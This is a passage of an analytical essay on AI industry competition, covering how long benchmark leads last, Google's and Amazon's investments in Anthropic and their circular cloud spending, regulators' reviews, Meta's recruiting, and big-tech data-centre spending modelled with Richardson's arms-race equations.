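The emergency did not last long. Altman said on the day of the release that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's figures less than he had feared, and that he expected to end the code red in January. OpenAI launched a health feature on 7 January 2026 and began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February. The main drawback of the code red was therefore a delay of some weeks in starting the advertising business.

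A popular product from a rival caused both emergencies, but Google could have waited longer to respond than OpenAI could. Google had enormous profits from search in 2022 and could have fallen behind for a year or two without running short of money. Goldman writes that OpenAI could not afford to slow down in 2025 because it was losing money and hoped to raise another $100 billion. Investors might not have supplied it if ChatGPT had stopped growing.

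### How long a technical lead lasts

GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, kept first place on Epoch's index for 352 days. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024 and was the first of 17 leading models up to June 2026. These held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. The six longest leads were:

| Model | Company | Reached the top | Days at the top |
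|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition and reports that the lead has "changed hands" 17 times. That overstates how often companies lost the lead, because Epoch counts models and OpenAI often overtook itself. For example, o1 took the lead directly from o1-mini, so OpenAI stayed in front for more than six months. OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro also led in succession from 10 June 2025 until Gemini 3 appeared that November. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI then held the lead from GPT-5.2 well into spring 2026.

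OpenAI has held five of the six longest leads, so it has been the most frequent leader since it released ChatGPT. But its rivals were seldom far behind. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, while the table in Epoch's analysis shows it trailing by 0.3. Epoch revises old scores as it adds tests, and it counts any increase as a new leader even if the difference is within the margin of error. Customers would hardly notice such a small gap, and many choose a model for its price or for one task.

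### Whether being first paid

Consumers rewarded OpenAI for being first. In late 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, up from 700 million in July, according to Mint. Google's Gemini had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million. A monthly count includes people who came only once, so ChatGPT's lead was larger than the difference between these figures, though Gemini was growing faster. By February 2026 the companies reported 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and 750 million monthly users for Gemini, so Gemini had gained on ChatGPT while ChatGPT kept growing.

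Anthropic opened Claude to the public in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT, and for years had far fewer users. Yet by the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was well above OpenAI's, because it sells mostly to businesses and programmers, who pay more than the average chatbot user. Holding back its first model in 2022 evidently did not ruin the company. This is some of the best evidence that a company could wait, though a delay of less than a year in a market that barely existed may have done much less harm than the same delay would today.

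Falling prices also limit what a leading company can earn. OpenAI charged developers $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023. Fourteen months later it charged $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, a better model. A company can charge a high price only while its model is among the best, so it has to keep paying to develop new ones.

Pichai said in a May 2025 interview that he expected all the large companies to do well. He argued that AI would be a bigger opportunity than all earlier technologies combined, and that some of the biggest winners might not exist yet (Lake, 2025, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won’t be just one winner*). Pichai had a strong interest in saying so, because a federal judge had ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search and was deciding on a remedy. Competition from AI was one of Google's main arguments for a mild one.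 The user and revenue figures since then still support him fairly well.

Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) makes a similar case from the web browsers of the 1990s. Netscape opened that market and was a stock market favorite in 1995, but Microsoft beat it by including its own browser with Windows. Google, which did not exist when the contest began, introduced Chrome in 2008 and eventually overtook everyone, though smartphone apps had made browsers less important by then. The comparison usefully warns against naming winners early. But a small team could write a browser, whereas a new company now needs billions of dollars of compute to train a frontier model, so a latecomer as small as Google was in 1998 would find it much harder.

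### Why a later lead could last longer

The browser story also suggests how one company could win even if its model is no better than the others. Microsoft already had its software on nearly every computer. Google can now place Gemini in its search engine and on Android phones, and in late 2025 Apple was preparing to use it for Siri. OpenAI's advantage is habit, because many people think of ChatGPT as AI itself. A chatbot that remembers a user's work and past conversations is also harder to replace. Habit kept people on Google even when Microsoft had a better product in Bing for a few months and promoted it on Windows. Such lock-in does not always favor the first company to release a product, and often helps the one that already has the most customers, which in 2022 was Google. Businesses that reach models through a cloud service can usually switch more easily than consumers.

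A more serious objection to Pichai's view is that the first company to automate AI research might pull away from the rest. If automation made research ten times faster, and the second company achieved it seven weeks after the first, the second company would stay seven weeks behind, but that gap would equal about 16 months of progress at the old pace. The gap would keep growing if each improvement made the next one come faster, or if the leader used its advantage to keep rivals from getting chips.

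Several things could prevent this. Experiments would still need compute, which AI researchers cannot produce by thinking faster. Rivals could hire the leader's staff or study its products, and several companies might automate their research at about the same time. The short leads since 2024 don't show whether automated research would give one company a lasting lead, because people still did most of the research in those years.

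## Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. They quit in 2020, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (Wang, Kerber and Dastin, 2026), and started the company the following year. Dario Amodei has denied the common story that they left because of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, but Anthropic soon needed similar deals.

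Anthropic's first money came mostly from individuals worried about AI, such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million, then went bankrupt that November. By then, training a frontier model was becoming too expensive for almost anyone except the large cloud companies, and Google and Amazon already rented out the computers that Anthropic needed. Together they now own more than a quarter of Anthropic, whose models compete with theirs.

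### Money paid and money promised

Headlines about these deals usually give the largest possible figure, which includes money that the investor will pay only if Anthropic meets certain conditions.

| Date | Investor | Paid | Promised | Purchases agreed around the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 or early 2023 | Google | About $300 million | None | Google as preferred cloud supplier |
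| September 2023 | Amazon | $1.25 billion | $2.75 billion | Amazon as main cloud supplier |
| October 2023 | Google | $500 million | $1.5 billion | Cloud contract reported at over $3 billion |
| March 2024 | Amazon | The $2.75 billion | None | None announced |
| November 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion, in stages to 2025 | None | Training on Amazon's own chips |
| Early 2025 | Google | About $1 billion | $750 million | None announced |
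| November 2025 | Microsoft | Part by February 2026 | Up to $5 billion in all | $30 billion of Azure |
| November 2025 | Nvidia | Part by February 2026 | Up to $10 billion in all | Up to a gigawatt of computing on Nvidia's chips |
| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion | Up to $20 billion | Over $100 billion of Amazon's cloud in ten years |
| By October 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion of the $20 billion | $15 billion left | At least $110 billion, through 2036 |
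| By October 2026 | Google | Nearly $20 billion | $20 billion | At least $114.5 billion, through 2033 |
| November 2026 | Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four others | $26 billion together | None | All seven are suppliers |

The table's early rows come from company announcements and press reports. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* confirms from Amazon's accounts that Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025, and InterCapital gives the April 2026 terms. Google's 2026 amount is the total it had paid by October, about $23 billion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, minus the $3 billion to $4 billion it had paid before that year.

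Amazon's total investment in Anthropic is probably $33 billion, of which it has paid about $18 billion. Hindustan Times gives about $18 billion paid and $15 billion to come. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* lists $13 billion invested, an option for another $20 billion, and up to $15 billion of financing on top, which would add up to $48 billion. The two accounts agree if the $15 billion is what was left of the $20 billion after Amazon had paid $5 billion of it. Amazon's quarterly report from July, summarized in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, showed $15 billion remaining.

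The same money can also appear in two announcements. One of Anthropic's funding rounds included $15 billion that the cloud companies had promised earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by Augment. Whatever Google spent in the November share sale, up to $10 billion, reduces the $20 billion it still owed.

After that sale the investors stood as follows:

| Investor | Share of Anthropic | Votes | Least that Anthropic must spend with it |
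|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | None | $110.0 billion |
| Google | 13.7% | None | $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft | Under 5% | None on the shares it bought in November | $44.9 billion |
| Nvidia | Under 5% | None on the shares it bought in November | No figure published |

The spending minimums come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic had raised the Google minimum by almost $7 billion in the week or so since its first public filing.

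Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic, but much of its investment took the form of convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%, Asianet Newsable reports, but a cap on its ownership prevents that for now. Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to send an observer. Non-voting shares, such as those Amazon and Google hold, generally become voting shares when their owner sells them to an unconnected buyer, according to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

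Amazon has also invested in OpenAI. In February 2026 it announced a $50 billion investment, committing $15 billion at the start and making the other $35 billion conditional. The total is more than it has promised Anthropic. Nvidia invested in OpenAI in the same round and has also invested in xAI. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and a small stake in Anthropic. Google bought shares in SpaceX in 2015, long before SpaceX took over xAI.

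### How invested money returns to the investor

Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for 10% of a laboratory. Over the next year, the laboratory spends $6 billion of that on the cloud company's servers, which cost $3.6 billion to run. New investors then put in $30 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. The cloud company's share shrinks to 9%, but is now worth $27 billion.

The cloud company's accounts for the year now show:

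- $6 billion of revenue
- $2.4 billion of operating profit on that revenue
- a $17 billion gain on its shares

It reports a pre-tax profit of $19.4 billion, although it has $7.6 billion less cash than when it started. Nobody has broken any rule, and the laboratory may not have sold anything.

Critics call this circular spending. Google's and Amazon's gains on their stakes last only as long as later investors accept Anthropic's valuation, and their revenue from Anthropic stops when the company runs out of investors' money, unless customers have started to pay by then.

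Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion from its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and $12.3 billion of that came from marking up their value after a funding round. In the second quarter, it marked up its Anthropic shares by a further $50.5 billion, AllMind reports.

However, Anthropic's customers were covering its computing bill by 2026. It had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of the year and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz points out that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. Most of the investors' cash had therefore not gone back to them as cloud fees.

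The complaint is stronger for the years ahead. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. If sales stayed at that level, its computing bills would slightly exceed them, and Anthropic would have to start using its investors' own money to pay them for computing.

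An Anthropic subsidiary rents equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and can pay up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash. The interest is normally 9% a year, and Anthropic adds it to the debt each quarter rather than paying it (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent becomes about $1.56 billion after five years. Broadcom gets a customer that might not otherwise be able to afford the chips, but it takes on the risk that Anthropic will never be able to pay for them.

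This links the companies' finances. PitchBook (2026) warns that if Amazon or Google pulled back, Anthropic would lose revenue and funding at the same time. If Anthropic's growth stopped, Amazon could lose cloud income and have to write down its stake in Anthropic in the same quarter.

### How Google earns money when Claude beats Gemini

Businesses can buy Claude through their existing accounts with Google, Amazon or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48%, or roughly $7.8 billion, in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that the fees Anthropic paid to its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion over the same months. Some of those partners are not cloud companies, so the cloud companies keep at most about a third of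 each sale.

Suppose a business moves $100 of spending from Gemini to Claude but still buys through Google's cloud. If Google's fee is 30%, it keeps $30. Anthropic spent about 48 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing in the second quarter. If it did all that computing on Google's machines, Google would collect about $48 more. Google would then take in about $78 of the $100 its customer spent on a rival's model, and it would own 13.7% of any profit Anthropic made from the rest.

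Google would still rather sell Gemini. It earns almost nothing from a customer who buys directly from Anthropic and whose requests run on Amazon's chips. Claude also doesn't support Google's search engine or Android phones, where Gemini helps protect the advertising business. But Google loses much less when a business customer chooses Claude than when one chooses a company that Google neither partly owns nor supplies.

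Anthropic gives up some independence in exchange for this convenience. In its filing, it describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models. It is trying to reduce its dependence on them through a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases capacity in data centres that other partners build and run. The first five-year lease costs $125.2 billion before interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Some of those data centres may still use Google's chips.

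### What the competition authorities decided

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. In January 2025 its staff reported that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the laboratories, rights to be consulted or to have exclusive terms, and in some cases part of the laboratories' revenue. The contracts also required the laboratories to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud.

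The staff's main worries were that the deals could make it harder for other start-ups to get computing power and skilled engineers, make it expensive for a laboratory to change suppliers, and give a cloud company confidential technical and business information about a competitor. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It described possible harms rather than harms that had happened, and the public version left out many of the deals' terms as trade secrets.

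Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at both of Anthropic's large investors as possible mergers, and dropped both cases before any full investigation:

- In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's British sales, and its combined market share with Amazon, were too small for the law to apply. It did not have to decide how much influence Amazon had.
- In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, the lowest degree of control that British merger law covers.

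When the decision on Google was made, Google had paid only a few billion dollars, and Anthropic was buying far less from Google than it has since promised to buy. The decision is therefore weak evidence about their relationship in 2026.

The US Justice Department made the most serious attempt to separate the companies. In November 2024, as part of its case against Google's search monopoly, it asked the judge to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, including Anthropic. The department feared that Google could use such stakes to control the next technology that threatened it.

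Anthropic objected, telling the court in February 2025 that a forced sale of Google's stake would lower Anthropic's value and make it harder to raise money. It argued that this would benefit its much larger competitors, including Google itself. Anthropic had an interest in keeping a rich investor, but it identified a real problem, which is that taking funding away from a small competitor could weaken the competition the sale was meant to protect.

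The department withdrew the demand in March 2025 and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. The court's remedy that September did not affect the stake. Court papers from the case, obtained by the New York Times, provided some of the few firm facts about the stake: Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, had no voting rights, and could not own more than 15%.

### Start-ups without independent suppliers

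Other leading AI start-ups share Anthropic's dependence on large technology firms. In *The real winners of the AI Race*, SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches and campaigns against corporate power, examined the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups, using figures that run to mid-2025. It found that 11 used Nvidia's chips, 10 relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for computing, and 9 sold their models through those three companies' platforms.

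Whether a cloud platform offers a start-up's model can determine who buys it. The European Parliament chose Claude to search its historical archives, but it could pick only from models on Amazon's cloud because European Union institutions had a purchasing agreement with Amazon.

SOMO concludes that the start-ups do little for competition, since the large companies profit whichever of them succeeds. That fairly describes who gets paid, but SOMO's counts are less useful for judging who has power over whom. A start-up that rents from three clouds can use each one's offer to bargain with the others, yet SOMO counts it the same way as a start-up that has no choice. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and wrote its own software to move work between them. SOMO could treat xAI as an exception, because Musk had the money to build a data centre in Memphis. By 2026 xAI's owner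 was renting computing to Anthropic, which had apparently turned to another competitor to avoid depending on the large cloud companies.

### Hiring a start-up instead of buying it

Two of the three start-ups that SOMO found outside the cloud providers' platforms, Inflection and Adept, had largely stopped competing. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff, and Amazon most of Adept's, in deals that also licensed the start-ups' technology.

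Microsoft's deal with Inflection shows how such a deal works. Mustafa Suleyman and two co-founders started Inflection in 2022 and raised about $1.5 billion, some of it from Microsoft, to build a friendly chatbot called Pi, which few people used. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, another co-founder and most of the roughly 70 employees. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, nearly all of it for a licence to use Inflection's models and the rest for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit. The company continued under a new chief executive, with a plan to sell AI services to businesses.

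Microsoft got the people and the technology without buying any shares. Such a deal is quicker than a takeover and leaves behind the start-up's debts and obligations. It may also avoid a merger review, because many merger rules are triggered by the purchase of a company or a controlling stake. Employees who are not invited to move can do badly, since they hold shares in a firm that has lost its leaders.

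The British authority decided in September 2024 that merger law covered this deal. It held that a team and its know-how could count as a business, so Microsoft had carried out a merger. It cleared the merger because Pi had so few British users that the deal would barely reduce competition. Google made a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024, reportedly for $2.7 billion.

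Unlike Google's and Amazon's investments, which kept a competitor going, these deals remove one. Inflection might have failed anyway, which was roughly the British authority's view. But founders learn from each deal that they can sell out to a large company without building a business, and there is one fewer laboratory that could have grown into a rival.

### Softer rivalry or more rivals

A company that owns part of a rival has less reason to beat it. If Google takes $1 billion of profit from Anthropic, it loses its own 13.7% share of that profit and comes out $863 million ahead. Taking the same amount from OpenAI would leave it $1 billion ahead. On these numbers, the stake gives Google slightly more reason to take business from OpenAI than from Anthropic, but little reason to go easy on Anthropic. There is no public sign that Google held back a version of Gemini, or raised its price, to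 protect its investment.

A better reason for concern is that the companies can learn about each other's plans. A cloud supplier sees how much computing a laboratory orders and when, which can reveal the timing and size of its next model. The FTC's staff had this kind of information in mind. The supplier could use it to compete harder, or both companies could start avoiding each other's best markets without making an agreement.

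Others argue that the investments added a competitor to the race. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion. No company of that size could have ordered hundreds of billions of dollars of computing without backers its suppliers trusted, and Anthropic's backers were largely also its suppliers. Anthropic now has more revenue than OpenAI, and its models regularly lead the rankings. Without investment from Google and Amazon, the most advanced models might have come mostly from OpenAI and Google.

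So far, this second reading fits the record better. But the funding terms reward speed. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, though Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract. Amazon releases its last $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity. Growing more slowly would delay Anthropic's funding, so Google and Amazon have funded another competitor and given it a financial reason to grow quickly.

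SOMO's description fits the market for cloud computing and chips better than the market for models. Three cloud companies and Nvidia collect money from nearly every laboratory, and their position changes little when one model overtakes another.

### How the stakes change the pressure on each company

The dates suggest that the investors watched each other. Amazon first invested in Anthropic eight months after Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, and one month later Google pledged up to $2 billion. But no published email from Amazon or Google explains its investment the way Kevin Scott's explained why Microsoft needed OpenAI. Each company also had the ordinary motive of winning a large cloud customer. Google's first stake probably dates from late 2022, so it may have had nothing to do with the alarm over ChatGPT.

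The results are hard to reconcile with a race in which the first company takes most of the reward. Anthropic released its chatbot after OpenAI, yet at the offer price of $83 a share Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $159 billion, nearly nine times what Amazon had invested by October. Amazon also doesn't need to know which laboratory will come first, since it owns part of two of the leading ones. The exception would be a laboratory that pulled permanently ahead by automating its own research. Amazon might then own a share of the profits, but without votes it would have no say in how that laboratory used its power.

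Neither Google nor Amazon has accepted a real loss on Anthropic, though Google rents out chips that its own researchers could use. Anthropic bears the greater risk. Amodei has said that if growth came a year later than planned, or was fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". He was talking about how hard it is to predict demand, but a company without rivals could wait to see the demand before ordering the computers.

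Anthropic cannot save much on its largest contracts by slowing down. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that if Anthropic spends less than the agreed $110 billion with Amazon, it must pay the difference, and that it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract. Anthropic's agreement to rent computing from SpaceX is more flexible. InterCapital reports that either side could leave that agreement, then worth up to $45 billion, on 90 days' notice.

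Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, and its share sale in November brought in more than $100 billion. Together, these sums would cover more than three years of computing bills at the rate due over the next 12 months, even if every customer left. The bills will rise after that, so permanently slower development could ruin the company, but a pause of several months would not. Google and Amazon have even more freedom to slow work on their own models, because they could still earn money from Claude.

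## Meta's hiring and the rise in data-centre spending

When Meta's own models disappointed in 2025, it had no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic to rely on. Its Llama models had been popular since 2023 because developers could download them and run them on their own computers. Many of those developers found Llama 4, which Meta released on 5 April 2025, weaker than they had expected. Meta had also entered a special chat version in LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. That version came second, while the one people could download did far worse. Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the team had "fudged" its results "a little bit" by using different versions for different tests. He also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved.

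In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that employs people to label and write training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with some of his colleagues. The deal resembled Microsoft's with Inflection, except that Meta also bought a large part of the company. Google, reportedly Scale's biggest customer, planned to stop using Scale, presumably because it did not want a supplier part-owned by Meta to see how Google trained its models. The deal therefore damaged the business Meta had just bought into, which suggests that Meta mainly wanted Wang.

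On 30 June Zuckerberg put Meta's AI work into a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang in charge. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. In a memo, he named 11 recruits, most of them from OpenAI and Google. He had also tried to buy the start-up of Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers in the 2012 auction. Sutskever refused, and Meta hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

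### Pay offers and counter-offers

The best-known figures for what Meta offered come from a competitor or from unnamed sources:

| Reported offer | Who reported it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Signing bonuses of $100 million for OpenAI's staff | Sam Altman, on a podcast | Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, called Altman dishonest; one recruit called it "fake news" |
| More than $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's AI models team | Bloomberg News, from unnamed sources | No confirmation |
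| About $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher | New York Times, from unnamed sources | No confirmation |
| Up to $1.5 billion over six years for Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab | Wall Street Journal, from unnamed sources | Meta called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

Altman had a reason to exaggerate, because his figure made the people who stayed at OpenAI look loyal and those who left look greedy. But Bosworth did not deny that some offers were enormous. He told employees that these offers went to a small number of people in senior posts, and that the totals combined several kinds of pay. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, gave firmer evidence in July 2025, when she told investors that pay for technical staff would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure.

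OpenAI responded quickly. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in late June that he felt as if someone had "broken into our home and stolen something", and that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp". In August it gave about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses, reportedly ranging from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million. In his message to them, Altman cited movement in the market. OpenAI had also raised pay in December 2015, when it feared counter-offers from DeepMind, but that involved far fewer people and far less money.

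The offers look less strange when compared with Meta's spending on computing. A researcher paid $250 million over four years costs about $63 million a year. Meta spent $72.2 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025, so a researcher who got 1% more useful work out of those assets would save the company roughly $700 million. It is hard to know in advance who can do that, and to keep them.

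Two recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI within weeks. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, mostly in older teams, and LeCun left soon afterwards to start his own company. Tulloch, who had turned Meta down in the summer, joined the company in October on undisclosed terms.

The first model from Wang's group, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. An assistant called Muse, which can shop and book appointments for its users, followed in September. In October, about 18 months after Llama 4, Meta released Muse Wonder, which it calls "our first frontier model" (Meta, 2026). According to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026), Meta's leaders rated Muse Wonder as equal to the models behind ChatGPT and Claude for programming and for legal and financial questions, but outsiders had not yet confirmed this. The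 Muse assistant had attracted more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in six weeks. Meta had money, computers and billions of existing users throughout, so its recovery shows that a rich company can fall behind for a year and return, but not that its most expensive job offers were necessary.

### What the four largest companies spend

Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last for years. At Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft it now goes mostly to data centres and the chips inside them, although Amazon's figure also includes robots and satellites. The table uses calendar years. Its last column shows free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure.

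| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, planned | Free cash flow, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $52.5 billion | $91.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Amazon | $78 billion | $128 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Meta | $39.2 billion | $72.2 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $76 billion | $118 billion | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
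| Total | About $245 billion | About $410 billion | $720–740 billion | |

Amazon planned at the start of the year to spend $200 billion and raised that figure in July, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Alphabet also plans a significant increase. Only Microsoft has lowered its forecast, which was $175 billion. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) attributes the cut to late deliveries of computing capacity that Microsoft rents from other companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Ukrainian summary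 of Financial Times reporting.

These plans are using up nearly all the cash the companies generate. According to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), the four spent $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $498 billion from their operations. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. Both are raising money from outside. Alphabet still made a profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter when its free cash flow was negative.

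Executives defend the spending by arguing that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. Google's Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" for Google than the risk of overinvesting, partly because it could find other uses for spare servers. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". A year earlier, he had said that many companies might be building too much, but that a company that fell behind would be out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

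Each company can be sensible to follow this argument, yet together they can still build too much. If five companies each build enough capacity for their best case, and those best cases include taking customers from each other, some of the capacity will stand idle. Spare servers also lose value quickly. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the September quarter went on short-lived assets such as chips, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026).

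### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, wrote his arms-race equations to describe exactly how rivals build in response to each other. Let *x* be one side's stock of weapons and *y* the other's. In his model the two stocks change over time like this:

*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

*dy/dt = lx − by + h*

The left side of the first equation, *dx/dt*, is the speed at which the first side's stock grows. It depends on three things:

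- *ky*: the rival's stock, multiplied by how strongly the first side reacts to it.
- *−ax*: the burden of the first side's own stock, which slows further growth.
- *g*: everything that would make the first side arm even if the rival had nothing. Richardson had grievances and ambitions in mind.

The second equation describes the other side in the same way. If the reactions are weak compared with the burdens (*kl* smaller than *ab*), both stocks eventually level off. If the reactions are stronger, the stocks keep growing until something outside the model stops them.

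Suppose two identical sides each have a burden of 0.4 and an independent drive of 20. If neither reacts to the other, each stops at a stock of 20 / 0.4 = 50. If each reacts with a strength of 0.3, the reaction offsets all but 0.1 of the burden, and each stops at 20 / 0.1 = 200. Each side then owns four times as much, but neither is ahead. If the reaction strength is 0.4 or more, their stocks never stop growing.

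For AI companies, *x* and *y* can stand for data-centre capacity. The burden includes the cost of replacing old chips and pressure from lenders and shareholders. Capital expenditure as a share of revenue is a rough measure of it. HeadTopics' *AI Investment Correction Hits Nvidia, Meta, and Alphabet Amid Valuation Reset*, citing the investment strategist Charlie Bilello, puts that share at 43% for Meta, 39% for Microsoft, 34% for Alphabet and 27% for Amazon. The independent part, *g*, is demand that would exist without any rival, for example from customers who want more computing than a company can supply.

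Richardson tested his model on the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913, and found that the yearly increase grew almost in a straight line with the total. The combined spending of the four technology companies shows a similar pattern, with larger increases as the total grows. They spent about $150 billion in 2023, and the total rose by roughly $95 billion in 2024 and $165 billion in 2025. It will rise by another $320 billion in 2026 if they follow their plans.

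Anything that grows by a similar percentage every year shows this pattern. The totals rose by 60% to 80% each year, which could mean that the companies were copying each other (a large *k*) or that they all saw the same demand growing quickly (a rising *g*). Telling these explanations apart requires evidence of why a company spent the money, or a case in which either demand or rivals' behaviour gave it a reason to spend more but the other did not.

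### The evidence for demand

Cloud companies have plenty of customers. In the September quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39% to $46 billion and Azure's by 48% to $33.2 billion. Google's rose by 103% to $30.7 billion, helped by sales of its own AI chips, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). Together the three businesses took in about $39 billion more than a year earlier, or nearly $160 billion at an annual rate. Their owners' capital expenditure in 2025 was about $340 billion. The comparison is crude, because it leaves out running costs and some of the capital expenditure went on other things, but the new revenue suggests that the companies are building to meet demand and not only to copy rivals.

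Customers have also signed contracts for years ahead. Google Cloud's backlog, the work that customers have ordered but Google has not yet delivered, nearly doubled in three months to more than $460 billion in spring 2026 (Business Standard, 2026, *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*). Asked about a bubble in October 2025, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that Microsoft still could not meet demand. "I thought we were going to catch up," she said (Bloomberg, 2025, *Meta, Microsoft test investors with AI-fueled spending surge*). A year later Jassy said that customers were "gobbling up" capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it.

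The timing of one round of increases is also evidence against the idea that the companies were simply copying each other. On 29 April 2026 all four companies reported their results within two minutes of each other, and Alphabet and Meta both raised their spending plans. Neither could have been responding to the other's announcement, though each may have guessed what the other would do. Alphabet's increase partly covered a company it had bought, and Meta's partly covered higher component prices. When prices are rising, spending is a poor measure of a build-up because a company can spend more without getting more computers.

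### The evidence for reaction

Much of the demand comes from rival AI companies. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google equals about a quarter of the spring backlog, and OpenAI has made an even larger commitment to Microsoft. For Google, an order from Anthropic is ordinary business, but Anthropic's need for computing depends partly on what it expects OpenAI to build, and OpenAI's need depends partly on what it expects from Anthropic and Google. A good deal of the demand that looks independent in a cloud company's accounts may therefore come from its customers reacting to each other.

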